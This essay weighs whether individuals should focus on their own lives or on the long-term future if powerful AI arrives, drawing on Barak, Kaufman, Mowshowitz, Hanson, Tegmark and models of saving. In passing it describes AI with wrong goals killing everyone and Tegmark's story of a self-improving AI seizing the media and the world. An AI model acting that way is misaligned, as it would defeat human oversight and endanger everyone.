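# Should individuals focus on their own lives rather than the distant future if powerful AI will determine outcomes?

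## The question and the terms it uses

Many people who study artificial intelligence expect that, this century, it will take over most of the work that keeps societies running, and perhaps most large decisions too. If they are right, what happens during that change could determine the long-term future. Some writers conclude that ordinary individuals can do almost nothing about the result, so most people would do better to enjoy their own lives and stop worrying about the distant future. Others accept the same forecast but conclude that effort matters most in the years before the change. The disagreement is partly about facts, such as how soon the change will come, how drastic it will be, and how much one person can affect it. It is also about ethics, since someone who could help might still be entitled to put her own life first.

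Suppose a 30-year-old nurse expects very capable AI to arrive within her lifetime and often reads AI news in bed. She has a few hundred dollars left over each month, which could go into her pension, a trip with her sister, or a group that campaigns for AI safety rules. She also has two free evenings a week, which could go to a choir, a course or local politics. If somebody told her to forget the far future and focus on her own life, it wouldn't be obvious how to follow that advice.

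### Worry, plans and effort

The advice could apply to what she worries about, how she plans her money and family, or where she puts her work and civic effort. People who think hard about AI often give different answers for each.

In *You will be OK*, an essay for anxious young readers, the computer scientist Boaz Barak advises people who face some probability X of a disaster beyond their control to focus on the remaining 1 − X. He points to the Americans and Russians who went about their lives under a real risk of nuclear war. Barak himself works on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, so part of his job is to reduce X. He still thinks that spending all his time worrying about it would be bad for his mental health and the quality of his work. His advice is about worry and doesn't settle how much effort people should put into reducing the risk.

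When Jeff Kaufman wrote *Personal AI Planning* (2024), he thought AI could bring serious changes within two to five years. This affects his effort at work, where he works on detecting pathogens. AI makes it easier for an attacker to design a dangerous one, so he wants a detection system in place quickly. But he has mostly ignored AI in his personal plans. He used historical returns and utility prices to decide on solar panels, books dance gigs a year or more ahead, saves for retirement, and is raising his children for what he calls "the world of the recent past".

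The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz is gloomier than either. In *AI: Practical Advice for the Worried* (2023), he wrote that if AI as capable as people came reasonably soon, it would very likely wipe out everything of value. Yet he told readers to keep saving for retirement, to have children if they wanted them, and not to run up debts, apart from a mortgage, in the hope of never repaying them. He also advised against just having a good time while it lasts, because he said the fun feels empty after a few months.

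That last answer helps clarify the advice to the nurse. In this debate, near-term living means giving most of one's attention, money and effort to one's own life and the people in it over the next few years or decades. It can include saving for a pension, caring for a sick parent or singing in a choir. Spending all one's money within months is a different plan, and few writers in this debate recommend it.

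Less prominent people make the same splits. When CyrilB (2025) asked *Are you living in accordance with your stated AI timelines?* on an online forum for effective altruism (a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources), a university teacher replied that he saw a high risk from AI or something else but carried on as always, happy with his family and his job. He added that his parents have four houses in a Swedish forest in case something goes wrong. Another user made his charitable decisions on the assumption that human-level AI was close, and otherwise took life day by day. A few forum replies can't show how common this is, but the nurse could stop reading the news in bed, keep paying into her pension, and give one evening a week to a campaign, or she could lie awake over AI and change nothing.

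### Why the distant future may not be distant

If the distant future is defined by date, the people alive in it will be other people. In *The case for strong longtermism*, the philosophers Greaves and MacAskill (2021) take "the far future" to start a surprisingly long time after a decision, say 100 years, when the nurse would be 130.

The events that determine the far future could happen much sooner. Scott Alexander argued in *"Long-Termism" vs. "Existential Risk"* (2022) that, for anyone under about 50, AI with the wrong goals might kill them and everyone they know, so the case for preventing this doesn't need to mention descendants in the year 30,000. He said the same of pandemics and nuclear war, where the typical project aims to prevent a disaster in the next 10 to 30 years.

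The overlap includes good outcomes as well. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, asks when people should build AI far more capable than themselves. He counts only the interests of people who already exist, although few decisions could matter more to distant generations. He compares building it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and on many of his assumptions, even a high chance of catastrophe is worth accepting.

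So the nurse can't treat her old age and the long-term future as separate concerns, because the same few years might determine whether she has an income at 70, whether medicine can fix her joints, and what sort of civilisation exists in 2500.

Alexander thought that concern for one's own lifetime and concern for the far future rarely lead to different actions in practice, because most people who care about the far future are trying to shape what happens up to the arrival of powerful AI, and a thoughtful person planning for the next hundred years would do the same. In a comment under Alexander's post, MacAskill called that agreement fragile. Developers might learn to control AI and then use it for lock-in, meaning that some regime or set of values becomes very hard to change for a very long time. People alive now could benefit while later generations lost a great deal. He also worried that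 people who cared only about the present generation, and thought the danger small, would want AI to arrive faster. Concern for her own old age gives the nurse a reason to want the change to go well, but not every reason that concern for the far future would give her.

### Definitions

Powerful AI is AI that does most of the work of running and developing an advanced society better than people do. Systems that planned a country's hospitals, invented its drugs and managed its power grid better than human staff would qualify, but a chatbot that drafts a nurse's shift notes would not. In *Broad Timelines*, a 2026 Forethought essay, the philosopher Toby Ord by contrast uses "transformative AI" to mean roughly AI that could take over from humanity if its goals were wrong, has made half of all people permanently unemployable, or has doubled the pace of technological progress. Some forecasters ask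 instead when AI could replace 99 percent of fully remote jobs, which could happen while people still had to do most of the work on a hospital ward. So two people who predict different years for such AI may only be using different thresholds.

An AI timeline is a forecast of when powerful AI will arrive, best given as a spread of probabilities over years. Ord's forecast for transformative AI has a midpoint of 2038 and an 80 percent range of 3 to 100 years away. The nurse would be 42 at the midpoint and between 33 and 130 across the range. In an interview later that year, Ord told Robert Wiblin that he couldn't rule out it arriving in nine months. The nurse has to plan around this spread, nearly all of which a single date would leave out.

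The hand-off is the transfer of most large decisions from people to AI systems. A country has gone through it if AI systems set the budget, decide court cases and direct the army while ministers sign papers they can't check. Powerful AI and the hand-off might arrive together, or people might keep the final say over systems more capable than themselves, at least for a while.

Leverage is how much a person's choice changes the probability or quality of an outcome. The nurse has a lot of leverage over whether she has savings at 60 but very little over who wins a national election.

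Expected value is the value of each possible result multiplied by its probability, added up:

$$EV = p_1 v_1 + p_2 v_2 + \dots + p_n v_n$$

Alexander compares two hypothetical options. The first has a 1 percent chance of preventing a nuclear war that would kill all 10 billion people on Earth, so its expected value is 0.01 × 10 billion, or 100 million lives. The second is certain to lift a billion people out of poverty. If poverty is a tenth as bad as death, this is also equivalent to saving 100 million lives, and someone who counts only people now alive might be indifferent between the two. Someone who also counts the generations who would never be born after such a war will strongly prefer the first.

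That second person is reasoning as a longtermist. MacAskill's post *'Longtermism'* (2019, later revised) defines longtermism as the view that making the long-term future go better is one of the main moral priorities today. Strong longtermism holds that it is *the* main priority. A longtermist might want a city to spend something on preventing engineered pandemics for the sake of people in 2500, while a strong longtermist would usually rank that spending above equally costly help for patients today.

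The strong version rests on the size of the future. Greaves and MacAskill use mosquito nets to measure the good that money can do soon. Nets save a life for about $4,000, so $100 saves 0.025 lives on average. They compare this with the number of people who might one day live. One estimate gives 10<sup>36</sup> future lives if humanity settled the Milky Way and filled it. Someone who gives that a probability of only 0.01 percent must still add 10<sup>32</sup> lives to the expected total. A tiny change in the odds of a good future can therefore outweigh any benefit in the present, provided somebody can bring the change about. Greaves and MacAskill extend the argument to individuals choosing a career or deciding where to give money. Their claim is comparative, and they don't regard the good a person can do now as small.

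### What might happen

Three outcomes dominate the debate. *Advances in AI will boost productivity, living standards over time*, an article by Wynne and Derr from the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, charts what each would mean for American living standards. In the catastrophe, machine intelligence overtakes human intelligence and humanity dies out. (Other writers add futures in which people survive but permanently lose control of events.) In abundance under AI, machines become able to produce everything and scarcity ends. In the third outcome, growth continues much as it has in the past. US output per person has grown by about 1.9 percent a year since 1870, through two world wars, the Depression, electrification and the computer, and AI might just keep that rate going. It might also add 0.3 percentage points a year for a decade, raising output per person by a few thousand dollars by 2050.

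In the last of these, the ordinary future, AI matters about as much as earlier major technologies, so wages, savings and careers still work much as they do now. Kaufman's shorter list has three outcomes: we all become rich, we are all dead, or AI turns out to be "not that big a deal", perhaps only as important as the internet.

The outcomes in between get less attention, and for the nurse they may be the most awkward. In *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy?*, Barr (2026), a governor of the US Federal Reserve, describes one he calls a "jobless boom". In this scenario AI improves and spreads so fast that it displaces many professional and service workers, while robots and self-driving vehicles take over much of manufacturing and transport. Output soars, but a large share of the population becomes essentially unemployable, and unless governments rethink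 the safety net, the gains go to a small group of owners and AI "superstars". People still need money, but a great many can no longer earn it through wages. Some paid work survives where customers value human contact, so the nurse might keep her job while her sister in accounting loses hers.

Economists at the AI company Anthropic model a similar range in three scenarios for the US economy to 2030 (Jones, Sacher and colleagues, 2026). In the modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth and a tenth of a point to unemployment. In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and the economy grows by 15 percent a year, a rate at which output doubles in about five years. Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) points out that the scenarios with the strongest growth also bring the most disruption for white-collar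 workers.

In another of Barr's scenarios, AI progress stalls for lack of training data, electricity or capital. The main danger is then to the financial system rather than to workers, as it was after Americans overbuilt their railways in the nineteenth century. AI would be about as useful as email, and the nurse's pension fund might still lose money. Barr adds that different sectors could follow different scenarios at different speeds. One outcome could also lead to another. For example, ten fairly ordinary years could be followed by a jobless boom, and then by abundance or disaster.

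How seriously to take the middle depends largely on whether AI will affect most people's fortunes in the same way. Some of the young readers who answered Barak feared a "permanent underclass" of people who failed to secure a place in time. He doubts there will be one, because he expects AI to turn out well for nearly everyone or badly for nearly everyone. Mowshowitz is less sure. He thinks starting with capital would be very important in some transformed worlds, while in others nobody would need to prepare. If Barak is right, the nurse's savings matter mainly in the ordinary future, but if people's fortunes diverge, those savings could matter more than they do today.

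### The main views

Four positions recur in the debate:

- AI will settle the long-term future and almost no individual can affect how, so most people should enjoy their lives and stop worrying about it, as the essay "Eat, drink, and be merry" argues and its author's short summary, *the park ranger scenario*, repeats.
- A person's private choices make the most difference if the future turns out ordinary, so people should save, study and raise children much as they would have done anyway, whatever they expect from AI.
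- Human choices made before the hand-off may shape everything after it, so people who can help should put their effort in now.
- People have a moral prerogative, a permission to give their own lives and projects more weight than an impartial count of benefits would, and so may put those first even if they could help.

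## The case for enjoying life because individuals will not steer the future

The fullest case for near-term living on these grounds is an essay by the anonymous writer Legacy Branch, with the slogan "Eat, drink, and be merry, for tomorrow we'll be AI". Legacy Branch imagines a morning in the mountains of Colorado in 2078. An 81-year-old, who would be about the nurse's age today, wakes up late to fresh coffee. A visiting granddaughter of 22 has never written a résumé and sometimes goes away for weeks to help seed kelp forests. Wolves have come back, and dragonfly-sized drones pass overhead, perhaps to count the elk. AI runs most of civilisation, and the 81-year-old has no say in any of it and feels fine.

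An anonymous essay is no authority on what AI will do, so the useful test is whether the conclusion would follow if the forecast were right. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Attempts to restrain AI permanently will fail.
2. The outcome that people can survive is a hand-off to AI systems.
3. Choices about design and governance in roughly the next 3 to 15 years will fix the terms of that hand-off.
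4. Few people can affect those choices.
5. For everybody else, a sense of duty without leverage produces only anxiety and burnout.
6. So most people should enrich their lives now.

The author uses "the terms of the hand-off" to mean the kind of keeper people end up with. A good keeper would be like a park ranger, who looks after the forest and mostly leaves the animals alone. People might instead get a zookeeper, or something far worse.

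Someone could accept that AI can't be restrained permanently and still campaign for AI rules. Suppose the nurse's group helped win a law that delayed powerful AI by ten years. Powerful AI would still arrive, as the author predicts, but researchers would have ten more years to make it safe, and the nurse would have ten more years of a working life she understands.

The claim that few people can affect the outcome is most convincing if AI comes soon, and it gets weaker with every extra decade because people have time to get into positions of influence. If the terms are fixed within three years, the nurse has little hope of reaching such a position. With fifteen years, she could finish a degree, change careers and work in AI policy for a decade. Ord's forecast is wide enough that the important choices might come much later than the author expects.

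Having little leverage is also different from having none. If the nurse's effort changes nothing, its expected value is zero however much is at stake, but if it changes the odds even slightly, Greaves and MacAskill's argument from the size of the future applies again. The author's argument therefore works only if the nurse's leverage is zero, or so close to it that an evening of campaigning is worth less than an evening of choir.

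The claim about anxiety and burnout is a psychological one about the *feeling* of duty. The nurse could stop feeling that duty and still go to the meetings, much as Barak works on alignment without worrying about it all day. But the author also has a moral point. On the common view that nobody is obliged to do what she can't, a nurse who really can't help isn't letting anyone down by singing.

### The exceptions

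The author argues that people close to AI safety or AI governance should act rather than relax, that everyone else should exert cultural and consumer pressure, and that nobody should make the transition worse.

Telling specialists to act is consistent with the argument. Its conclusion was only that most people can relax because they lack leverage, and that reason doesn't apply to a safety researcher or an official drafting AI rules. But people can gain leverage. The nurse could train in health policy and help decide how hospitals use AI, or she could keep her job and send $200 a month to a group whose staff already talk to legislators. If the exception covers everyone who could gain leverage or pay someone who has it, the argument may no longer apply to most people.

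The author's request for cultural and consumer pressure is harder to reconcile with the rest of the argument. Asking a customer for this pressure makes sense only if her individual choice can change something, and if it can, so might her vote, her letter to a legislator or an evening she spends campaigning.

The time required might explain the difference. Switching from one company's chatbot to another's takes ten minutes, so even a very small influence could justify it, while an evening a week for ten years is a lot to give up. The advice would then be to do the things that take little time and skip the ones that take a lot. That's sensible, but it relies on weighing the time an action takes against its benefits, so the author can no longer simply say that most people are powerless.

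The author might also say that customers matter as a group, even though no single customer does. The same is true of voters and protesters. This is a problem for anyone who gives this advice in public, because a writer who persuaded a million readers to ignore AI policy would weaken the pressure the author calls for.

The ban on making things worse makes sense if people can do harm, even if they have little power to do good. An engineer who leaked a dangerous model, for example, might do more harm than any one colleague could do good. Or the ban may be an ordinary moral rule, like the rule against buying stolen goods, which holds even when one purchase makes no difference. But then people have duties even when they can't affect the outcome, and it's odd to claim that a sense of such duties brings only anxiety.

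So the exceptions contradict the argument only if its premise is that ordinary people have no leverage. If the premise is that they have a little, the exceptions narrow the argument to something like "don't build your life around this", which is much milder than the slogan. The nurse could follow that advice and still give the campaign an occasional evening.

### Whether a 30 percent chance is enough

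The author claims that the advice follows even for a reader who gives the forecast only a 30 percent chance. A fairly sympathetic reader could easily arrive at about that figure. Someone who gave each of the first four premises a 75 percent chance, and treated them as independent, would give all four together about a 32 percent chance (0.75<sup>4</sup> ≈ 0.32).

In the other 70 percent, at least one of the premises is false, and several of the ways the forecast could fail would make the nurse's effort more valuable. If permanent restraint could work, campaigners have more to win than the author thinks. If the window stays open for fifty years, she has time to become an expert. If more people can affect the outcome than the author supposes, she may be one of them.

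Suppose she has one free evening and must choose between the campaign and the choir. The campaign is worth *B* to the world if the forecast is wrong and nothing if it's right. The choir is worth *C* either way. (This assumes that she can measure both on one scale, which is a big assumption.) If *p* is the probability that the forecast is right, the choir is the better choice when

$$C > (1-p)B$$

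At *p* = 0.3, she should choose the choir if it is worth more than 70 percent of *B*, the campaign's value in a world where campaigning helps. If *B* is 10, the forecast lowers the expected value of campaigning from 10 to 7. If the choir is worth 6, she should still campaign. If it is worth 11, she should choose the choir whatever she thinks about AI. The forecast changes her decision only if the choir is worth between 7 and 10. At *p* = 0.9, the campaign's expected value would fall to 1, and the forecast would change her decision if the choir were worth anything between 1 and 10.

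A proponent could reply that one person has almost no leverage in the other 70 percent either, so *B* was always tiny. That may be true, but then the forecast about AI adds hardly anything to the argument. The same reasoning would count against individuals bothering with large political problems in general, including a nurse in 1985 deciding whether to attend meetings about nuclear weapons.

A 30 percent chance is more than enough reason for the nurse to stop worrying, since lying awake doesn't help at any probability. It looks too low to justify drastic changes to her finances, because she would still have a large chance of needing her pension. A trip with her sister would be worth having in almost any future. The advice is safest where following it does little harm if the author turns out to be wrong.

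### Hanson's challenge

The economist Robin Hanson uses a different argument to reach a similar view, that individuals have little leverage over the distant future. In *Future Influence Is Hard*, a blog post from around 2018, he asks readers to imagine living a thousand years ago with a rough idea of where civilisation was going, such as knowing that an industrial revolution would probably happen within the next few millennia. Hanson thinks they would still have found it very hard to do anything concrete that substantially changed civilisation's course. They might have slightly improved the chances of their family, or perhaps their nation, mostly over the next few years or decades.

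He thinks this has been true at almost every time and place. So either he's wrong about the past or today is very unusual, and anyone who claims that individuals now have exceptional influence needs to give a concrete reason.

Hanson was answering the physicist Max Tegmark, who had discussed his book on AI in Danaylov's podcast interview *Physicist Max Tegmark on Life 3.0* (2018). In the passage Hanson quotes, Tegmark denies that anything about the human future is inevitable. He calls the present situation very unstable and says it could go in several directions. He says that after 13.8 billion years of history, people alive now can make "a spectacular difference for the future of life" throughout much of the cosmos for billions of years. He sees complacency as the greatest risk, because people who believe the outcome is inevitable won't put in their best effort. He had similarly told IEEE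 Spectrum that decisions made on Earth during our lifetime may well determine the fate of the universe.

Tegmark also criticized Hanson's book *The Age of Em*, which describes a world run by "ems", software copies of human brains. By Hanson's own account, that age might last only about two calendar years. Tegmark thought people should try to make the billions of years after it as good as possible. Hanson replied that people can influence those later years only through the events in between, so someone who can't think of a way to influence the age of em has even less chance of influencing what comes after it.

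Each man also has a theory about why people misjudge their influence. Tegmark compares talk of inevitability to psychological warfare. Hanson sees no agency waging such a war, and suspects that people overrate their influence because talking about the distant future lets them show off their values. Both could be right about the psychology, but the nurse still couldn't work out from their theories how much influence she has.

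In *Tegmark's Book of Foom*, his review of *Life 3.0*, Hanson looked for the concrete reason he wanted. *Life 3.0* opens with a story about a small team that sets an AI system to work on programming AI systems. Within five hours it has redesigned its own software four times and is better than people at that task. Over the next few months it takes over the news media, education and finally the world. Tegmark argues that people made fire safe by learning from their mistakes, but that even one mistake with a sufficiently powerful technology might be too many.

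Hanson wrote that technology has mostly improved gradually and that leading teams have usually been only modestly ahead. He found little in Tegmark's 350-page book to show that AI would be different, apart from Tegmark's suspicion that a simple and very powerful design can be found.

But if Tegmark's story came true and a small team secretly took over the world in a few months, this century would be extremely important, and the nurse would still have no influence over the outcome unless she had helped to pass some law before the team started. Tegmark could be right that "we" can make a spectacular difference even if nearly everyone included in that "we" makes none. Legacy Branch would agree with him that the stakes are enormous, but disagree about how many people have any control over them.

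### Why small changes wash out

In *Human Legacies When Robots Rule The Earth*, Hanson (2016) explains why influencing the future is so hard by comparing history to a river. He imagines someone standing in the water who wants to affect a friend miles downstream, where the river meets the ocean. Splashing, heating the water with a torch, or dropping in a rock won't do it, and even a dam may only work until it overflows. Similarly, a new sandwich shop may simply put another one out of business, and an inventor may change little if somebody else would soon have had the same idea.

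Hanson thinks some actions do have lasting effects. Constitutions and languages last because they are hard to change, although for the same reason few people ever get the chance to change them. Savings can grow faster than the economy. If someone's savings earned 5 percent a year while the world economy grew by 3 percent, their share of the world's wealth would roughly double in 35 years, though it would still be minuscule. By far the most common way to influence the distant future, over billions of years, has been to have offspring who have offspring of their own. So for Hanson, some parts of near-term living, such as saving and raising children, are among the standard ways of influencing the distant future.

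In 2016 Hanson expected ordinary AI to need two to four centuries before it could do almost all jobs, though he thought the technology for ems might be ready within roughly a century. Ordinary AI has since progressed faster than he estimated, and I think this changes what his argument supports. *Future Influence Is Hard* allows that people have some influence over the next few decades. If powerful AI were centuries away, that influence would end long before it arrived, but on Ord's forecast it might last until then. Hanson's medieval forecaster had to influence events some seven centuries later to affect the industrial revolution, while the nurse would only have to influence events twelve years away at the midpoint of Ord's forecast.

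The transition to AI is still easier to influence than what comes after it. Hanson expected that a direct move from human workers to ordinary AI would be jarring and would likely replace many existing social arrangements entirely. A rule the nurse helped win in 2030 might therefore no longer matter by 2050.

Extinction is different because nothing later can reverse it. In another post, *Long Legacies*, Hanson wrote that cutting the chance of a full and permanent collapse of civilisation from 1 percent to 0.5 percent would be a huge benefit to our descendants. Even a reader who doubts that anyone can predictably improve the distant future has some reason to care about preventing extinction. It would be worth less if a non-human civilisation of equal value might replace ours, perhaps 75 percent less in an illustration from Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, but it would still be worth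 something. Nobody in the year 1000 could build a weapon or a machine that might end civilisation everywhere, which seems to me a fairly concrete reason why today is unusual. But this is about what humanity can do, so most of Hanson's doubt about what any one individual can do remains.

Hanson thinks individual influence is probably minor, but he doesn't conclude that people should just enjoy themselves. He thinks those who want to use their influence should aim for small variations on the most likely scenarios. In the 2016 article, he suggests that someone who wants security in a future robot society to be decentralised could promote decentralised security in computer systems now. Someone who fears that a few firms will dominate an industry could try to keep it competitive today. Hanson would advise the nurse to look for a modest project of that kind, while Legacy Branch would probably advise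 her to go to choir practice.

### The older advice

Legacy Branch's slogan adapts a proverb that, according to Grammarist, combines two passages from the Bible. In Ecclesiastes 8:15, the speaker commends mirth because people have nothing better under the sun than to eat, drink and be merry. The other biblical uses are mostly critical. The part about dying tomorrow comes from Isaiah 22:13, where people feast on oxen and wine when the prophet thinks they should be mourning. In 1 Corinthians 15:32, Paul says that people might as well eat and drink if the dead are not raised, but he believes that they are. In Luke 12:19, a rich man tells himself to relax and be merry because he has enough stored up for many years, and he dies that night. He feels sure of his future, which is nearly the opposite of Legacy Branch's reason for enjoying life.

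Intertextual Bible's *Texts in Conversation* points out that listeners in the Greco-Roman world would have heard Luke's phrase as a jab at the followers of the Greek philosopher Epicurus. The jab was mostly unfair. In *Letter to Menoeceus*, Epicurus does call pleasure the beginning and end of a happy life, but by pleasure he means freedom from bodily pain and from trouble in the soul. He writes that this comes from "sober reasoning" rather than drinking bouts and luxurious food, and that bread and water give the highest pleasure to someone who is hungry. He also thought people should put up with long pains that lead to greater pleasures, so he would not have objected in principle to saving for old age.

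Epicurus reached this calm without believing that people were powerless. He laughed at the idea that destiny rules everything, and held that some things happen by necessity, some by chance and some through our own agency. The future, he wrote, is "neither wholly ours nor wholly not ours". His cure for fear was the argument that death is nothing to us, because we are never there to experience it, so fearing it beforehand is a groundless pain. This might help the nurse if she lies awake thinking about extinction. It would help much less if she's afraid of ten years without work, because she would experience those years.

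Epicurus told his followers to keep out of politics where they could. *Epicureans on Friendship, Politics, and Community* explains that politics usually disrupts tranquillity, while a community of friends protects it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epicurus* (2005), he held that a wise person would die for a friend before betraying one, and his will provided for his friends' children. An Epicurean nurse would probably choose the choir over the campaign to protect her peace of mind, even if the campaign had a fair chance of success. This reason for avoiding politics applies even to someone who could help, so it needs a moral defence that Legacy Branch's argument from powerlessness doesn't provide.

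## The case for planning as if ordinary life will go on

Whatever the nurse decides about politics, she still has to make decisions about her pension, her training and whether to have a child. Barak, Kaufman and Mowshowitz disagree about how likely AI is to end in disaster, but all three would tell her to keep planning as if she will grow old. None of them thinks an ordinary future is certain, and Mowshowitz doubts that the world would go decades without a big upheaval even if AI fell short of everyone's expectations. But most private plans are useful mainly if life stays fairly ordinary, so it makes sense to make them for that future.

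### How much each future should count

Kaufman ignores AI in most of his personal plans because, if everyone ends up rich or dead, it will hardly matter whether he showed more foresight than other people in saving, investing or raising his children.

The general rule is that a future's weight in a decision is its probability multiplied by the difference the choice makes there. If the nurse is choosing between A and B, the weight of future *i* is

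$$w_i = p_i\,[v_i(A) - v_i(B)]$$

where *p<sub>i</sub>* is the probability of that future and *v<sub>i</sub>(A)* is how well things go there if she picks A. She adds up the weights and picks A if the total is positive. This gives the same answer as comparing expected values, but it makes it easier to see that a very likely future can carry almost no weight, because A and B may turn out equally well in it.

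Suppose someone could take a two-year evening course that leads to a better-paid nursing job. If ordinary life goes on, the course is worth a net 10 points to her. If AI brings abundance or catastrophe, she gets nothing for her two years of evenings, a loss of 2 points. If she gives the ordinary future a 40 percent chance, the course has an expected value of 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 2 = 2.8, so she should take it even though it will probably be a waste of time. At 10 percent, the expected value is −0.8 and she should skip it. The break-even chance is one in six.

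The extreme futures still matter somewhat, because preparing for an ordinary life means giving something up in those futures too. Kaufman can safely ignore them only when that sacrifice is small.

Barak's advice to focus on the 1 − X leads him to a similar position. He works on alignment at OpenAI, and many readers took the title of *You will be OK* as a promise from someone inside the industry. In an addendum of 1 January 2026, he separated a prediction from a working hypothesis. He predicted that AI will most likely improve life for the vast majority about as much as it has improved since pre-industrial times. His working hypothesis was that people should live from day to day as if they will be OK, even though they might not be. The hypothesis doesn't depend on the prediction, so the nurse could think disaster 80 percent likely and still use the hypothesis for choices that only matter in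 the other 20 percent.

One reader objected that people guard against bad outcomes even when the chance is less than even, for example by wearing seatbelts and not smoking. Barak agreed, and had used the seatbelt example himself. Under the rule, a seatbelt is worth wearing because it takes a second to fasten and could save a life, even though a crash is unlikely on any one trip.

Another reader imagined a ship's captain who hears of an 80 percent chance of hitting an iceberg and recommends thinking about the other 20 percent. The captain is wrong because he can steer, so his choices matter most if the ship is heading for the iceberg. Barak, however, was writing about risks a person can't control, and he told his critics that he wasn't trying to talk anyone out of campaigning for AI regulation or a pause.

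### Why this differs from living for today

Legacy Branch and Mowshowitz would both let the nurse take the trip with her sister. They would be more likely to disagree if she stopped her pension contributions to pay for it.

Several of Mowshowitz's reasons for keeping up a normal life are about the present. He thinks that if someone isn't ready for an ordinary future, they will feel stressed now, find it harder to relate to other people, and find it harder to admit a mistake if their forecast turns out wrong. He also thinks that spending heavily now at the expense of later life is a bad trade, because each extra dollar of spending brings less pleasure than the last. Ruining their old age wouldn't make them a great deal happier at 30. Even the most extreme forecasters he had seen, who thought doom within the decade highly likely, left enough years for the bills to come due.

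Debt shows the problem most clearly. Someone who takes out a loan due in 2033 because she expects the world to have ended by then must still decide what she'll do if it hasn't. If she plans to repay, she has to start preparing now, so she hasn't gained much. If she doesn't plan to repay, being wrong by a few years could ruin her. Mowshowitz recalls that staff at the RAND Corporation, who planned for nuclear war, didn't pay into their retirement accounts because they didn't expect to live long enough to need them. He thinks this may not have been so crazy, given what they knew. But the war didn't come, and anyone who had no other savings would have reached retirement short of money.

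He does allow some adjustment, such as doing the most important things on a bucket list early. Wise (2024), in *Raising children on the eve of AI*, is similarly trying to be "more grasshopper, less ant" with her family, with more hugs and more travel, even when the travel means missing school. Her children still go to school, and she still prepares them for jobs. The nurse could likewise take the trip this year instead of in five years, and keep the pension. Wise and Kaufman are married, so their agreement counts for less than that of two strangers.

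### How much to save

A simple model shows how far a belief about AI should change saving. Suppose the nurse has one budget to divide between now and later life, with no other income later. She spends *c*<sub>1</sub> now and *c*<sub>2</sub> later, and *p* is the chance that her savings will matter. Economists often use a logarithm to represent the fact that an extra dollar helps a poor person more than a rich one. She then wants to maximise

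$$\ln(c_1) + p\ln(c_2)$$

If she saves a share *s* of the budget, then *c*<sub>1</sub> = 1 − *s* and *c*<sub>2</sub> = *s*. Saving slightly more costs her 1/(1 − *s*) in satisfaction now and brings an expected *p*/*s* later. At the best share these are equal:

$$\frac{1}{1-s}=\frac{p}{s}\quad\text{so}\quad s=\frac{p}{1+p}$$

If savings are certain to matter, she saves 50 percent. At *p* = 0.4 she saves about 29 percent, and at *p* = 0.1 about 9 percent. The starting figure of 50 percent is unrealistically high because the model has two equal periods and no state pension. (Interest makes no difference to the best share here, because it multiplies whatever she saves.)

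Saving falls more slowly than the probability at first. When *p* drops by 60 percent, from 1 to 0.4, her saving drops by only 43 percent. So on this model, someone who thinks savings will probably be pointless should save less than her parents did. That fits Mowshowitz's answer, which was to save most, but not all, of what one would otherwise have saved.

He gave that answer in 2023, and the right amount to save changes with *p*. A reader of the LessWrong forum's copy of his post, *AI practical advice for the worried*, later asked for an update because some forecasts had shortened to about three years. The reader thought a stall in AI was now less likely than world leaders adopting a halfway sensible policy. If the reader is right, and if savings matter only when AI stalls, the nurse should save less than she would have in 2023.

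That last condition may well be false. In Barr's jobless boom, AI takes most people's wages but shops still charge for food. *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* explains why money might still matter in such a world. If machines can replace human effort, whoever owns the machines no longer needs workers, and society has less incentive to look after people who have only their labour to offer.

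Suppose the nurse earns $100 now and, in an ordinary future, will have $50 later from part-time work and a state pension. Without AI, she would save $25 and have $75 in each period. If she instead thinks there is a 40 percent chance of the ordinary future and a 60 percent chance that savings won't matter, she should save nothing, because the $50 is enough to fall back on.

But if half of that 60 percent is a future in which she has no income and still needs money, she should choose her savings *S* to maximise

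$$\ln(100-S)+0.4\ln(50+S)+0.3\ln(S)$$

She should save about $31, more than she would have saved without AI. If the jobless future has only a 10 percent chance, the ordinary one 60 percent, and one where savings are irrelevant 30 percent, she should still save about $22. An unlikely future can have a large effect on her decision because each dollar is worth so much to someone with no income. Adam Gleave, who runs the AI research organisation FAR.AI, told reporters he saves more for roughly this reason, according to Dagens PS's *AI-experten sparar inte till pensionen*.

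The result depends on what other help she would get. If the government paid her $25 in the jobless future, the best amount in the 40–30–30 case would fall from $31 to about $20.

Alexander thinks well-off people in Silicon Valley exaggerate the need to build up wealth. In *Open Thread 415* he argues that if AI doesn't transform the economy, human labour won't be obsolete, and if it does, a little capital will become worth a lot. After hundredfold growth, $25,000 in the stock market today would be worth $2.5 million.

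That may take too long to help the nurse. At 15 percent growth a year, the rate in Jones and colleagues' extreme scenario, an economy takes about 33 years to grow a hundredfold. If her savings grew at the same rate and she lost her job after ten years, her $25,000 would have become about $101,000. That would help a lot, but she might have to live on it for a long time. Alexander's argument works better for someone who keeps her wages until most of the growth has happened. It also assumes that she owns shares in the companies that grow and that nobody takes them from her.

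### Musk's advice not to save

In January 2026, Elon Musk told listeners to the podcast *Moonshots with Peter Diamandis* not to worry about saving for retirement in 10 or 20 years, because "it won't matter". *Elon Musk says saving for retirement is irrelevant* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that he expected AI to surpass the intelligence of all humans combined by 2030. He also predicted that robots would eventually outnumber people, that within five years everyone would have better medical care than any now available, and that people would have an income that let them get whatever they wanted.

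US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Fox News in July that he agreed with Musk's prediction, according to Raw Story's *Bessent says Americans won't need retirement savings* (2026). Musk repeated the prediction on X on 29 October in reply to a user who wasn't worried about "questionable financial decisions", as quoted in NDTV's *Elon Musk With $868 Billion Net Worth Says Saving Money For Future* (2026).

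Schrager, in *Musk Is Wrong About AI and Retirement*, replied to the January advice. She is a fellow of the Manhattan Institute, a think tank, and an optimist about AI. In the column, which also ran as The Straits Times' *AI may be useful, but you still need to save for retirement*, she considers what savings would do in several futures:

- AI works like railways or electricity. Those inventions transformed life without an abrupt jump in growth. Share prices would rise, though probably not enough to make up for how little Americans save.
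- AI speeds up innovation itself. If it cures cancer, people will live longer and need money for more years. They will also want human company and care, and the wages of people who provide it will probably rise.
- AI disappoints. The data centres don't pay off, the stock market falls for years, and the government has less tax revenue to spend on pensions.
- AI kills everyone, in which case Musk is right that nobody needs to save. Schrager doesn't think this should dictate anyone's retirement strategy.

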